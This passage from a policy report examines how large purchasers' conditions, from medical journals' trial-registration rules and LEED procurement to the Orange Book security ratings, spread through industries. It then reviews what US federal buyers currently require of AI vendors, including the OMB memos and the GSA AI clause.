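The 2026 study can't separate these explanations, though Céspedes and colleagues think, plausibly, that Plan S and the publishers' deals both had a strong influence. In a 2023 review, *Do Open Access Mandates Work?*, Azadbakht, Radniecki and colleagues found only five earlier studies sound enough to use. Openness rose after most of the mandates in those studies, but the reviewers could not establish that the mandates caused the increase. The case for an effect on a funder's own researchers therefore rests mainly on the NIH in 2008, when one funder changed its rule on a known date, and the case for spillover to everyone else is weaker.

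### Twelve journals and the trial registries

A drug company could run ten trials, publish the three that went well and make the drug look much better than it is. Trial registries make this harder because researchers enter each trial in a public database before it starts, with its design and what it will measure, so outsiders can notice if the results never appear. Registries existed by the early 2000s, but researchers left many trials out of them.

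In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose 12 member journals included *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that these journals would stop considering unregistered trials for publication. Any trial that began after 1 July 2005 had to be registered before it enrolled its first patient. Trials already under way had until 13 September to register.

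ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, held 13,153 trials in May 2005 and 22,714 that October. By April 2007 it held over 40,000 and was gaining more than 200 a week, according to *Update on Trials Registration*, which Laine, Horton and colleagues (2007) wrote for the committee. Some of the first jump was a backlog of older trials. The effect of a backlog is easier to see in Japan, where registrations peaked around September 2005 and then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years, according to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*. Registrations on ClinicalTrials.gov fell much less, from an average of about 460 a week between May and October 2005 to about 220 a week over the following year and a half.

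Twelve journals required researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first patient. These journals publish only a small fraction of the world's trials, but their rule affected many more because researchers had to decide whether to register before anyone knew the result or which journal would publish it. Anyone who hoped to publish in a leading journal had to register at the start, since they could not fix the omission later. A buyer of AI could similarly announce that it will consider only systems whose developers registered their planned safety evaluations before running them.

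Companies had feared that registration would be burdensome and "stifle competition". A company that registers alone shows rivals its plans and learns nothing about theirs, but a common deadline makes all companies disclose their plans at the same time. The rush to register around the deadline fits this coordination account, but it would also be expected if researchers feared losing a publication. The journals could have separated the two explanations only by withdrawing the rule, and they kept it.

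Other journals copied the registration rule, although the committee makes policy only for its members. Many did so before the first deadline passed, according to ICMJE (2005), and scores more followed by 2007. *Registration of clinical trials* (Bhatt, 2008) describes how the editors of 12 Indian journals then agreed to require registration for the trials they published from 2010. Funders and lawmakers also began requiring registration. Japan's health ministry made it a condition for its research grants from April 2007, and a US law of September 2007 required it for many trials.

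This is the clearest spillover in the scientific cases, because the 12 journals had no power over any of these bodies. But the journals may not have caused all of it. Governments were already considering laws in 2005, and the World Health Organization was building its own network of registries, so some adopters may have been responding to the same public concern as the journals.

### What the entries contained

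The rule did reduce the most blatant evasion. Under earlier arrangements, many companies had withheld even the product's name, according to Applied Clinical Trials. Between May and October 2005, the share of companies' trials registered with a vague name for the treatment fell from 10% to 2%.

The most important item in a trial's registry entry is the primary outcome, the measure by which the trial is supposed to succeed or fail. Researchers who can choose it after seeing the data can usually find something that looks like success. *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* (Huić, Marušić and Marušić, 2011) examined 152 trials that the committee's journals published between September 2005 and April 2008. In 39% of them, the primary outcome field was blank at first registration, though most of those entries gave the information elsewhere. In 20 trials, the researchers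 added a primary outcome after first registering. Some may only have been filling in a blank, but a reader can't easily tell. The journals published trials with missing fields even though the committee had declared such entries inadequate.

Late registration was also common. *Registration of randomized controlled trials in nursing journals* cites a study of 698 trials in five of the founding journals, which found that 96% gave a registration number but only 60% had registered in advance. Registering after a trial has started is enough to pass an editor's quick check but protects much less against selective reporting.

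Enforcement was weaker still among the journals that followed the committee's lead. More than 2,900 journals support its general guidelines, but a 2014 survey found that editors don't consistently insist on advance registration, according to *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study that found no registration for 28% of the trials in ten leading medical journals, and another study that put the figure at 39% for a wider sample. A journal gave up almost nothing by copying the rule, but enforcing it would have meant turning away good articles because their authors registered late.

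The journals' rule didn't cover results. In 2007 the editors said they would still consider a trial for publication if the researchers had posted a summary of under 500 words in the registry, but warned that a more detailed posting might count as prior publication. So researchers who disclosed full results early risked losing the publication that had made registering worthwhile. The journals' leverage came from researchers wanting to publish with them first, so the journals were badly placed to demand that results appear elsewhere. The editors did suggest that others consider requiring a summary two years after data collection ended if the researchers had published nothing by then.

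By some estimates, up to half of all clinical trials are never published. A registry lets outsiders see that an unpublished trial exists, but not what its results were. Similarly, a buyer who asked an AI vendor only for a list of its safety evaluations would learn which evaluations had been run, but not their results.

### Statements about data

Many journals and funders now want researchers to share the data behind their articles. Researchers usually respond with a data availability statement, a short note on where readers can find the data. In *How did data sharing evolve in the decade since the FAIR Principles?*, Samuel and Mietchen (2026) used a computer program to classify these statements in 6.9 million biomedical articles. The share of articles with a statement rose from 1.8% in 2011 to 67.9% in 2025.

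Preparing data that others can use may take days, far longer than the minute it takes to write a statement about its availability. In 2025 only 10.5% of articles had a statement that named a repository, a public archive for data. Another 19.3% offered the data "on request", but people who ask often don't get it. When researchers in two earlier studies wrote to authors who had made this offer, they got the data in fewer than two in five cases in one study and fewer than one in five in the other.

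The program also gave each article a score from 0 to 10 and sorted the scores into bands. The "fully compliant" band, which requires a named repository, grew from 0.1% of articles to 10.5%. The band below it, called "compliant", shrank from 74.1% to 21.7%. These labels describe only the scores, and nobody checked the articles against a particular funder's or journal's rule.

The "compliant" band lost most of its share partly because the total number of articles grew so much. The band grew 2.4-fold, from about 82,000 articles to 195,000, but the total grew 8.2-fold. Many of the newer articles went into a "partial" band, which grew from 1.5% to 23.6%, largely because their authors called the data open without saying where to find it.

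The scoring rules explain much of the rest. Almost all the "compliant" articles of 2011 had no data statement. They qualified because their text contained what looked like an accession number, a code that identifies a record in a scientific database, which earned them at least 6 points. An identical article with a statement that its data were available on request scored 1 point, because only the statement counted. The share of articles with apparent accession numbers stayed at roughly 75% to 80% throughout. Many articles could therefore have dropped out of the "compliant" band without their authors sharing any less. The 74.1% was probably also too high to begin with, because the program can count gene names as accession numbers.

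Samuel and Mietchen suggest that mandates moved a small group up to full compliance and a larger group down to partial compliance. The move up is more convincing, because an author has to name a repository to be scored as fully compliant. The move down could be mostly an effect of the scoring. They also compared articles from before and after each major funder's mandate and found no clear improvement for any funder, but the same scoring problem affects that comparison.

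Established journals hardly changed. Among 2,082 journals with enough articles before and after 2016, the typical one raised its share of articles that name a repository by 1.1 percentage points. Differences between fields were much larger. Structural biology, where researchers have long put their results in shared databases, scored highest and declined least, while public health scored lowest, probably in part because patients' data are private. This pattern fits the "normative" process, in which people carry the habits of their profession with them, better than it fits pressure from funders.

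Authors adopt the expected form while their practice changes much less, which is close to the pattern Meyer and Rowan described. Publishers handled data statements in a similar way. In December 2018 a standards group recommended a label that lets computers find the statements, and within a year 40% of articles with statements carried it. A publisher can label every statement by changing its production system once, so by 2025 Frontiers had the correct label on 99% of its articles with statements and MDPI, another large publisher, had it on almost none. The label spread fast because it took little work to add, but it had little to do with data sharing. Articles with the correct label scored slightly lower on data sharing than articles whose statements had only an ordinary heading.

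## When have large purchasers changed an industry's practice, and when have they failed?

Scientists depend on a few funders and journals more than most companies depend on any one customer. A company that dislikes a buyer's condition can often sell to someone else, so purchasing is a harder test of whether conditions spread and a better guide to what AI buyers could expect. The best evidence of success comes from Californian cities that wanted greener buildings. The most relevant failure for AI is the US Department of Defense's attempt, over almost two decades, to get the computer industry to build secure systems.

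### Green buildings in California

LEED is a certificate for environmentally friendly buildings, which the nonprofit US Green Building Council launched in 1998. A developer registers a planned building, earns points for measures that range from installing bike racks to cleaning up a polluted site, and gets the certificate after construction ends. The fees are about $2,500. Extra design work and paperwork add roughly $30,000 for a building of typical size, and greener materials may add more.

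Some cities started to require LEED for their own new buildings. Irvine's 2005 rule, for example, covered new public buildings over 5,000 square feet. Private developers didn't have to follow these rules. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, used records from 735 Californian cities between 2001 and 2008 to test whether private developers adopted LEED anyway.

Cities with such rules were larger, richer and better educated than the rest, so their developers might have built more green offices anyway. Simcoe and Toffel therefore grouped cities by population and by the share of local cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough sign of how much residents cared about the environment. They compared each adopting city only with cities in its group that had no rule, and dropped any city without a counterpart, including the state's four largest. That left 26 adopting cities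 and 180 controls. The two sets were also alike in income, education and solar installations, although the matching had not used these traits.

They then made a similar comparison for cities that had no rule but bordered a city with one.

| | Adopting cities | Neighbouring cities |
|---|---|---|
| Cities, and their matched controls | 26 and 180 | 80 and 291 |
| Extra private LEED registrations per year | 2.1 (about 30%) | 0.15 (12%) |
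| Extra accredited professionals per year | 9.2 (22%) | 0.7 (about 10%) |

The accredited professionals are architects, contractors and others who have passed an exam on LEED. The percentages understate the effects because they compare one year's gain with the average city's total for the whole period. Three years after adopting its rule, a city would have gained about six private registrations, while the average city in that comparison had a total of 7.4. City governments' own registrations rose by 0.56 a year, so the private response was almost four times the direct effect.

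Private developers in the neighbouring cities, which had adopted no rule, also registered more buildings than developers in the matched controls. This helps to rule out another explanation for the extra registrations, that cities favouring green buildings also gave private ones faster permits.

The evidence is weaker when Simcoe and Toffel follow each city over time. Registrations in adopting cities grew faster after the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because 26 cities is a small sample. The difference was significant in neighbouring cities, but professionals there had begun to earn accreditation faster even before the rules took effect. Public debate before a vote could explain that, as Simcoe and Toffel suggest, but so could an unmeasured regional trend. The direction of the effect seems fairly secure, but the 30% is best treated as a rough figure.

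Simcoe and Toffel also tested why private developers followed. If the rules had worked by making people aware of LEED, they should have had the most effect where residents already cared about the environment. If they had worked by making existing suppliers cut their prices, small cities should have gained the most, because large ones already had plenty of competition. Simcoe and Toffel found neither pattern. The remaining explanation is the coordination problem from the theory of standards, in which developers were waiting for architects who knew LEED and architects were waiting for developers who wanted it.

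Such a deadlock can exist only if each side responds to the other. To check this, Simcoe and Toffel looked at rules in cities 25 to 50 miles away, which would affect a local developer mainly by increasing the number of trained professionals in the region. More professionals led to more private registrations, and each private registration led to about three more accredited professionals in the same city. A deadlock was therefore possible, though these results don't prove there was one.

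Simcoe and Toffel warn against expecting the same result where government buys little. In the US, government pays for 26% of maintenance and repair construction. Developers also had a financial incentive, since certified buildings rent for 3% to 5% more. LEED was only just becoming the leading standard when the cities chose it. Safety evaluation has no settled standard yet either, so a large AI buyer could help establish one, but it is much less clear that customers would pay extra for a tested model.

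### Carbon questionnaires from large customers

Some large companies ask their suppliers to report their greenhouse gas emissions. CDP, a nonprofit formerly known as the Carbon Disclosure Project, collects the answers for companies such as Microsoft and L'Oréal. Answering is voluntary, although a supplier may not feel free to ignore such a large customer.

Many suppliers ignore large customers' requests for information. In 2008, 19 customers asked 2,318 suppliers and 634 answered, or 27%, according to CDP's *The power of supply chains to change the world* (2019). By early 2016, 75 customers were asking 7,879 suppliers, and Bloomberg's *Many Suppliers to Top Companies Acknowledge Risk of Climate Shock* (2016) reports that almost half failed to respond. In 2019, 125 customers sent more than 13,000 requests and almost 7,000 companies answered. The response rate roughly doubled between 2008 and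 early 2016 and then hardly changed, although many more customers had joined. The 2019 rate may be understated, since some companies may have received several requests. The number of companies that answered still grew about elevenfold from 2008 to 2019, a large increase for a request with no formal penalty.

Jira and Toffel (2013), in *Engaging Supply Chains in Climate Change*, used CDP's data on thousands of suppliers in 49 countries to study which suppliers answer buyers' requests for climate information. They found that suppliers were more likely to answer when requests from buyers were more common and when the buyers seemed committed to using the information. Suppliers in more profitable industries and in countries that regulate greenhouse gases were also more likely to answer. The same factors affected how complete the answers were and whether suppliers would make them public.

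Most of this fits the fixed-cost account. A profitable firm can more easily afford to measure its emissions, and a firm that already has to measure them for a regulator has done much of the work. California's disclosure law has put large frontier developers in a similar position. The finding about commitment adds a factor that the cost calculation left out. Suppliers apparently try to judge whether anybody will read their answers, and put in less effort if they think nobody will.

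A study of this kind compares suppliers that differ in many ways, so it can't prove that a buyer who showed more commitment would get more answers. It also doesn't show whether disclosure reduced emissions. Voluntary requests can also reduce emissions, according to IESE Business School's *How voluntary disclosures can make supply chains more sustainable* (2025), though suppliers already planning cuts may be the most willing to report.

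### Accessibility reports

Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy technology that disabled people can use. To show that a product qualifies, vendors usually fill in the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template, a form from their own trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council. For each technical criterion, the vendor marks whether the product supports it fully, partly or not at all. The completed form, called an accessibility conformance report, is the vendor's own assessment unless the vendor chooses to pay for an outside check.

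These accessibility reports have spread well beyond federal agencies. CARLI, a consortium of Illinois libraries, collects them from its vendors and publishes them, according to its *VPAT Repository*, although vendors don't have to complete one. The form now has editions for European rules and international web standards as well as Section 508, and the University of Idaho's *VPATs and Accessibility Statements* describes the resulting report as the leading global format. A vendor can therefore write one document and send it to nearly every customer that asks.

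American universities have their own legal duties on accessibility, so a library that asks for a report may be protecting itself from a complaint rather than copying federal buyers. It mainly took the paperwork from the federal rule. That was still useful, because a small library would have struggled to write its own questionnaire and persuade a large publisher to answer it.

The reports' accuracy is a bigger problem, and few researchers have tested it. Librarians who compared vendors' claims with automated scans of a few pages of each database concluded that buyers shouldn't take the reports at face value. Their check was limited because software can't judge many of the criteria. Willis and O'Reilly (2020) reviewed databases by hand in *Filling the Gap in Database Usability*, and cited earlier research showing that a product can meet the standards and still be unusable for some people. Librarians,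 accessibility specialists and procurement officers interviewed for *Voluntary Product Accessibility Templates* tended to see the reports more as marketing than as rigorous documentation.

Some reports rest on more evidence. EBSCO (2024), which sells research databases to libraries, cites a formal audit by an outside firm, Deque Systems, and its own continuing tests. But the audit dates from January 2023 and the report from September 2024, so part of the evidence was already 20 months old when the report came out, and the product had changed since the audit.

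Before buying or renewing any database, University of Washington staff score the vendor's accessibility report and try to navigate the product using only a keyboard, according to UW Libraries' *Libraries E-Resource Accessibility Testing*. They also negotiate accessibility terms into the contract. The keyboard test won't find every fault, but it takes little equipment and doesn't rely on the vendor's word.

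### The Orange Book

Around 1970 the US military wanted computers that could hold classified files while also serving people without clearance to see them. It first paid contractors to develop such systems. In the late 1970s it decided instead to rate commercial products against published criteria, hoping that vendors would build security into the computers they sold to everyone. The criteria came out in August 1983 and are known as the Orange Book because of the colour of their cover. A centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) rated the products.

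The ratings ran from D, for products that failed, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A C2 system had to identify each user, control who could open which files, and keep a log. From B1 up, a system also had to label files by secrecy and prevent users from passing secrets to people without clearance, even by accident. The centre expected vendors to start at C2 and work up to higher ratings, because it assumed banks and other companies would want the stronger controls too.

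Lipner (2015), who had worked on the military's early security projects, writes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that by 1990 it was clear commercial customers would not use those controls. Even the military found them awkward, and an experimental email system built on the same principles was almost unusable. The computer maker Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system in 1990 for lack of buyers. IBM developed a B2 operating system for personal computers, then gave it to a consulting firm.

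The government had already lowered its sights. In July 1987 it ordered agencies to provide C2-level protection within five years on any shared computer whose users were not all entitled to see the same sensitive information. The slogan was "C2 by '92". Lipner's yearly counts suggest that this helped:

| Years | Evaluations completed, all ratings |
|---|---|
| 1984–1987 | 10 |
| 1988–1991 | 14 |
| 1992–1995 | 39 |
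| 1996–1998 | 13 |

Evaluations peaked at 17 in 1994, two years after the deadline. Some of these were repeat evaluations of new versions, so the number of different products was smaller.

### Why the ratings came too late

Vendors took three to six years to develop and release a product, and the centre often rated a version only after a newer one had replaced it. The National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well* reports that by 1990 the centre was completing about five evaluations a year. One staff member told the Academies' committee, "We don't speed things up." The centre had few evaluators, many with little experience of complex systems.

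Much of the delay came from arguments over what the criteria meant, such as whether a C2 system had to control access to every object inside it, or whether operators in a locked machine room had to log in like everyone else. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls that settling such a point took weeks, months or sometimes years. Schaefer had helped write the criteria and found that the writers often disagreed about them. Each ruling became a precedent, and precedents tended to add requirements, which people at the centre called "criteria creep". IBM's security software RACF, which an early draft had named as an example of C2, received only a C1, for reasons that Lipner and Schaefer remember differently.

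This made it almost impossible for vendors to predict the cost and date of a rating. Some cancelled projects because the hardware had become obsolete while they waited. The centre introduced a way to extend a rating to later versions without starting again, but Schaefer says that during his time there it couldn't agree on how to apply this to the higher ratings.

Microsoft's Windows NT shows what the delays meant for a buyer. The centre gave NT its C2 rating on 31 July 1995, after the Pentagon had bought nearly 100,000 copies over three years, according to Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995). The rating covered version 3.5, and only when it was not connected to a network. Microsoft submitted version 4.0 in October 1997. That version was four years old when it earned C2, and strictly speaking the rating applied only on particular Compaq machines, according to Menke's *If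 you need C2 security, you'll have to stick with NT 4.0* (2000). Agencies that needed a C2 rating would have to wait at least two more years for Windows 2000.

Sun Microsystems stopped submitting products for NSA testing. One of its managers explained in FCW's *DOD ignores security policy* (1998) that the process took years and the approved version was obsolete by the time testing ended. Sun used laboratories in England instead, which finished in months, but the NSA did not accept their results for systems that handled classified information.

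### Buyers who would not wait

Federal buyers often accepted products that fell short. The Navy chose Windows NT 4.0 for its ships before the NSA had rated it. Its programme manager argued that the version the NSA had already rated was useless to a Navy that needed networks, and that 4.0 had the same security features even though it had not been evaluated.

The rules allowed this. The central sentence of the 1987 policy required the protection but did not mention a rating, although a Pentagon directive of 1988 did call for evaluated products. Where no suitable rated product existed, or a programme couldn't afford to move its software to one, the agency's own analysts could examine the system instead. Baker's *Assessing Controlled Access Protection* explains how. This was a reasonable interim measure, but it also let agencies keep buying unrated products while the list of rated ones was short.

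Procurement law could undo a requirement too. The Air Force dropped a C2 condition from a tender for personal computers because no conforming product was available. When only one operating system had a B2 rating, a procurement officer refused to let the Air Force ask for B2, saying this would be anticompetitive. The National Academies' committee found that, of 30 federal tenders from 1989, 13 specified the official security standards and five set no security requirement. Schaefer adds that nobody could get even the rating centre's own director and most of its office chiefs to use the products on its list.

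As a result, the National Academies' committee concluded, vendors had little reason to seek ratings, because going without them had not noticeably hurt sales. Vendors often risked almost no revenue by going unrated, however large the government's nominal share of the market. Lipner, however, says that agencies found it hard to buy a commercial operating system that had never been evaluated at C2. Both accounts can be right if vendors kept one rated version on the list while agencies bought a newer, unrated one.

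Commercial buyers had even less reason to care about ratings. Vendors told the committee that companies associated the Orange Book with the military and found its jargon confusing. A rated product was also likely to be old and hard to use. Commercial buyers could also see that the customer who had written the rule was buying unrated products, roughly the opposite of the example Irvine set for its developers.

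### What remained

The Orange Book probably did some good. Individual logins, file permissions and activity logs are now standard, and most large vendors of the time had their operating systems evaluated for them. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added these features anyway. Lipner thinks the costs outweighed the benefits, mainly because government was too small a part of the market to change how vendors built their products.

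A rating also probably didn't make a computer much safer. Soon after NT received its rating in 1995, a demonstration showed that an intruder could start the machine from a floppy disk and read or delete files without running the security features the NSA had examined. When independent researchers began to look for flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, evaluated products held up no better than others.

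An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book in 1999 and inherited many of its problems. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office found that agencies often had only old versions of products to choose from and that the scheme's American managers had no evidence that it improved security, as Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006) reports. Companies routinely waited years, and a 2004 industry report put the cost of evaluating a single product at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, according to Federal News Network's *NSA revamps processes to more quickly approve commercial technology*. In 2014 the American managers decided that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth the money and replaced them with narrow tests of specified features. The Pentagon's inspector general, DoD OIG (2025), has since raised concerns about the evaluation process, after an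 audit of how the department had handled security holes in products from the software company Ivanti.

### How far the likeness to AI goes

AI developers replace their models much faster than computer makers replaced operating systems in the 1980s, and qualified evaluators are again scarce. If an AI buyer insisted on a rating that took two years, nobody would still be using the model by the time it was rated. The Windows NT 3.5 rating applied to one version on a few machines, and AI results are just as closely tied to a version and its settings. AI is harder in one respect, because a developer that hosts its model can change or withdraw it while customers are using it, whereas an agency could keep running NT 3.5 for as long as it liked.

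But the Orange Book was slow partly because its evaluators read design documents, asked for more of them, and debated whether a design satisfied a sentence in the book. A safety evaluation mostly tests a model's behaviour, and once the test exists, an evaluator can repeat it quickly on a new version. The UK's AI Security Institute finished its July 2026 cyber runs in four days. Building a good test and interpreting the results take much longer, so faster repetition removes only some of the delay.

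The Orange Book also required much more than information. To earn a B rating, a vendor had to add controls that most customers disliked, then either sell those customers a worse product or maintain two versions. Requiring a vendor to test its AI model and report the results does not change the product for other customers, so they would have no reason to resist, and they might read the results. This is probably the most important difference, and it makes the AI case more like the carbon questionnaires. The difference would disappear if buyers later required safeguards that made a model less useful.

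There is less agreement, however, about what to test in AI than there was about computer security when the Orange Book was written. The Orange Book drew on more than ten years of shared research, and its rules seemed precise to the people who wrote them, but evaluators still spent months on the meaning of a phrase. A vaguely worded condition on AI would invite the same disputes, and the vendor would usually have newer models on sale before anyone settled them.

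### What separated success from failure

These four cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. Still, a few conditions fit all of them reasonably well.

| | Did the buyer hold to its condition? | What did suppliers gain elsewhere? | Who could do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green building | largely, for its own buildings | higher rents | anyone who learned LEED |
| Carbon disclosure | it only asked | an answer of use to several customers | the supplier |
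| Accessibility | it varied | one report for many buyers | the vendor |
| Orange Book | often not | very little | for years, one government centre |

The first factor is whether the buyer gives up anything to enforce its own rule. Californian cities paid for certified buildings, and the extra buildings they registered gave architects a reason to study the standard. Federal agencies wanted software with the C2 security rating, but they wanted current software more. Vendors watch how many exceptions buyers make, even if each exception for an urgent purchase is easy to defend. The number of exceptions will also determine how much force later federal minimum requirements have, such as FedRAMP for cloud services and the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules for contractors.

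Compliance also has to benefit customers who never asked for it, or at least not burden them. Higher rents gave developers a reason to register buildings that no city would buy. Suppliers and software vendors could reuse the same document with other customers. But a B-rated computer was a burden to anyone without classified files, so vendors who built one had only a single, unreliable customer for it.

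LEED and the Orange Book differed just as sharply in their capacity to meet demand. An architect in 2004 could sit the LEED exam for about $350, so the number of qualified people grew with demand. For most of the Orange Book's life, a single centre did the evaluations. Its staff could finish only a handful a year, and every new order from an agency lengthened the queue. Private laboratories joined only near the end. If a large AI buyer required outside evaluations now, a shortage of competent evaluators might limit the result more than vendors' unwillingness.

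The timing of an evaluation matters more for software than for buildings, because a building stays much the same for decades after it is certified. Vendors could update their own accessibility reports whenever they liked, which helped the reports keep up with the software but made them less reliable. The Orange Book required a thorough independent check, which produced reliable information about products that people had stopped buying. Neither is a good model for AI, where a buyer needs an independent result while the version is still on sale.

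Finally, the practices that spread did not always produce the results buyers wanted. Simcoe and Toffel counted LEED registrations but did not measure energy use, and LEED awards its points mostly for design. Accessibility reports reached thousands of buyers, but there is little evidence that the products became easier to use. Vendors gave the Pentagon its C2 security features, but attackers still broke into the systems.

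## What do AI buyers require vendors to disclose today?

Most of what AI buyers require in late 2026 concerns their own data, such as where a vendor stores it and whether a developer may train on it. When buyers ask about safety, they usually request only documents the vendor already has. The US federal government has some of the most detailed terms. Its agencies can request a developer's system card and run their own tests on a model they have bought, but no government-wide purchasing rule requires a vendor to check whether its model could do serious harm.

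### Three White House memos

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing rules in memos, and agencies write those rules into their contracts. In 2024 the Biden administration's memo M-24-18 told agencies to get enough documentation from vendors to judge the risks of AI that could affect people's rights or safety. For generative AI, it also recommended contract terms on testing, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The memo had little time to change what vendors do because the Trump administration replaced it in April 2025.

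The replacement, M-25-22, is mainly about competition. It directs agencies to avoid depending on a single vendor and to prefer AI made in the United States. A companion memo, M-25-21, requires agencies themselves to test an AI system and write an impact assessment before using it for a "high-impact" purpose, such as deciding who gets a benefit. An agency buying a benefits chatbot would therefore check whether it gives applicants correct answers, but would have little reason to check whether the underlying model could help someone write malware.

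The third memo, M-26-04, calls for more documents, but for an unrelated reason. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in government. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by OMB director Russell Vought (2025), tells agencies how to apply the order to large language models (LLMs), which answer prompts in ordinary language. The order's two principles are truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them, as Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) explains.

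To check this, agencies must request at least four things: the acceptable use policy; a card describing the model, system or data; resources for users; and a way for users to report bad outputs. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* adds that the cards should include a summary of training, the risks identified and how the developer reduced them, and "model evaluation scores on LLM benchmarks". For some uses, agencies may also ask about system prompts (the standing instructions a vendor gives a model) and safety filters, according to Lawfare. ExecutiveGov notes that agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned.

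The memo has made the system card a routine federal request, which helps anyone who later wants to ask for more. The developer usually writes the card, so even a request to a reseller produces information from the company that trained the model. But a vendor could meet the request for scores with results from mathematics or coding tests, which almost every leading developer already publishes. The memo sets no minimum for safety evaluations, and agencies request the card mainly to judge neutrality. The memo is also temporary. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* says it enters into force on 11 March 2026 and expires on 11 December 2027, unless OMB's director intervenes.

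### The GSA clause and how it shrank

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can order from, so its terms can reach many vendors at once. Its new AI clause, 552.239-7001, took effect for new solicitations on 19 October 2026, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", which lets an agency use new terms before it finishes making a formal rule. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned a 6 November update to add the clause to its schedule contracts, which are long-term agreements open to many agencies.

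GSA wrote three versions of its AI clause in seven months. It released the first on 6 March as part of a routine contract update and gave vendors two weeks to respond, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). It later extended that deadline. In June it published a second draft for formal comment, with comments due by 3 August, according to GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The third version, issued on 28 September, is in force.

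The table compares the versions. Its March column comes directly from GSA's draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The other two columns come mainly from Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026) and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

| | March draft | June draft | September version |
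|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | any for AI capabilities | those in which an LLM processes government data | those in which an LLM is a material feature and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Suppliers covered | anyone who provides, runs or licenses the AI | four defined roles, each with its own clause | those that do AI work and handle government data |
| Foreign AI | banned, including components | maximise use of US-controlled LLMs | maximise use of US-controlled LLMs |
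| Security incidents to report | any, confirmed or suspected | any affecting a company that handles government data | those affecting the contract's LLM that may affect government data |
| Neutrality | "commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | a duty to follow them | "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |

The clause's final scope leaves out a lot of AI that contractors use. The clause applies when an agency buys a chatbot for its staff and they type government records into it. It normally doesn't apply when the agency hires a consultancy whose employees use a chatbot to draft a report, even if the chatbot processes some government data. The clause also doesn't apply when the AI is incidental to the product, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

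GSA widened the policy's scope in one respect. The June draft exempted LLMs inside common commercial products such as word processors, Mondaq reported, but the final version expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. This could matter a great deal, because an office assistant built into software an agency already uses may reach more employees than a separately purchased chatbot.

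### Which suppliers have to answer

The June draft drew more than 75 comments, many about the flow-down. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for models it doesn't control. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the whole rule. Nvidia worried that the rule would bind the publisher of a freely downloadable model who has no contract with the government and never sees its data. Because such a publisher couldn't comply, Nvidia argued, the rule would shut open models out of federal contracts.

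Trade associations made similar points. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, welcomed some of the June revisions but considered the flow-down unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members account for a significant share of sales through GSA contracts, argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that contractors can answer only for what they control, and that they can't guarantee a model's neutrality or make a developer reveal its intermediate steps.

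GSA largely accepted the argument about control. It dropped the four roles, and the main contractor now passes terms only to suppliers that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI and handle government data while doing so. The contractor doesn't have to pass the foreign-control terms to suppliers of open-source components or of fully open models, whose code, training data and weights are all public. The exception doesn't cover models whose weights alone are public, according to FedScoop.

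This works well for protecting data but poorly for safety evaluation. Suppose two small firms each sell an agency an assistant. The first sends every question to a frontier developer's servers, so the flow-down applies to the developer because it handles government data. The second downloads a model and runs it on its own computers. The flow-down doesn't apply to that model's developer, which handles no government data, although it may be the only company that has tested the model for dangerous abilities. The second firm can offer the agency only what the developer has published, plus any tests it can afford to run itself.

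Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that a contractor must report incidents, model changes and foreign modifications, but may depend on its model provider to learn about them. The contractor remains responsible to the agency even if the provider doesn't share this information and the contractor is too small to make it do so.

A contractor can use the flow-down terms in its subcontracts, attestations from subcontractors and records of its own due diligence to show compliance. It can also use existing audit reports or certificates, including those from FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services. Reusing these reports and certificates saves vendors from paying for the same check twice, but none of the evidence a contractor can use has to include safety evaluation results.

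### What contractors must report

A contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning about it. It must also report a security incident that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data within 72 hours of discovering it, then send daily updates until it has resolved the problem. Contractors with FedRAMP authorisation can reuse reports they already file under other federal rules if those reports contain substantially the same information and the contracting officer gets them at the same time.

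New York's law also sets a 72-hour deadline, but for critical safety incidents at frontier developers. If a model gave a user detailed help with a cyberattack but caused no breach of government data, the GSA clause would not require the contractor to report it as a security incident, though other terms in its contract might apply.

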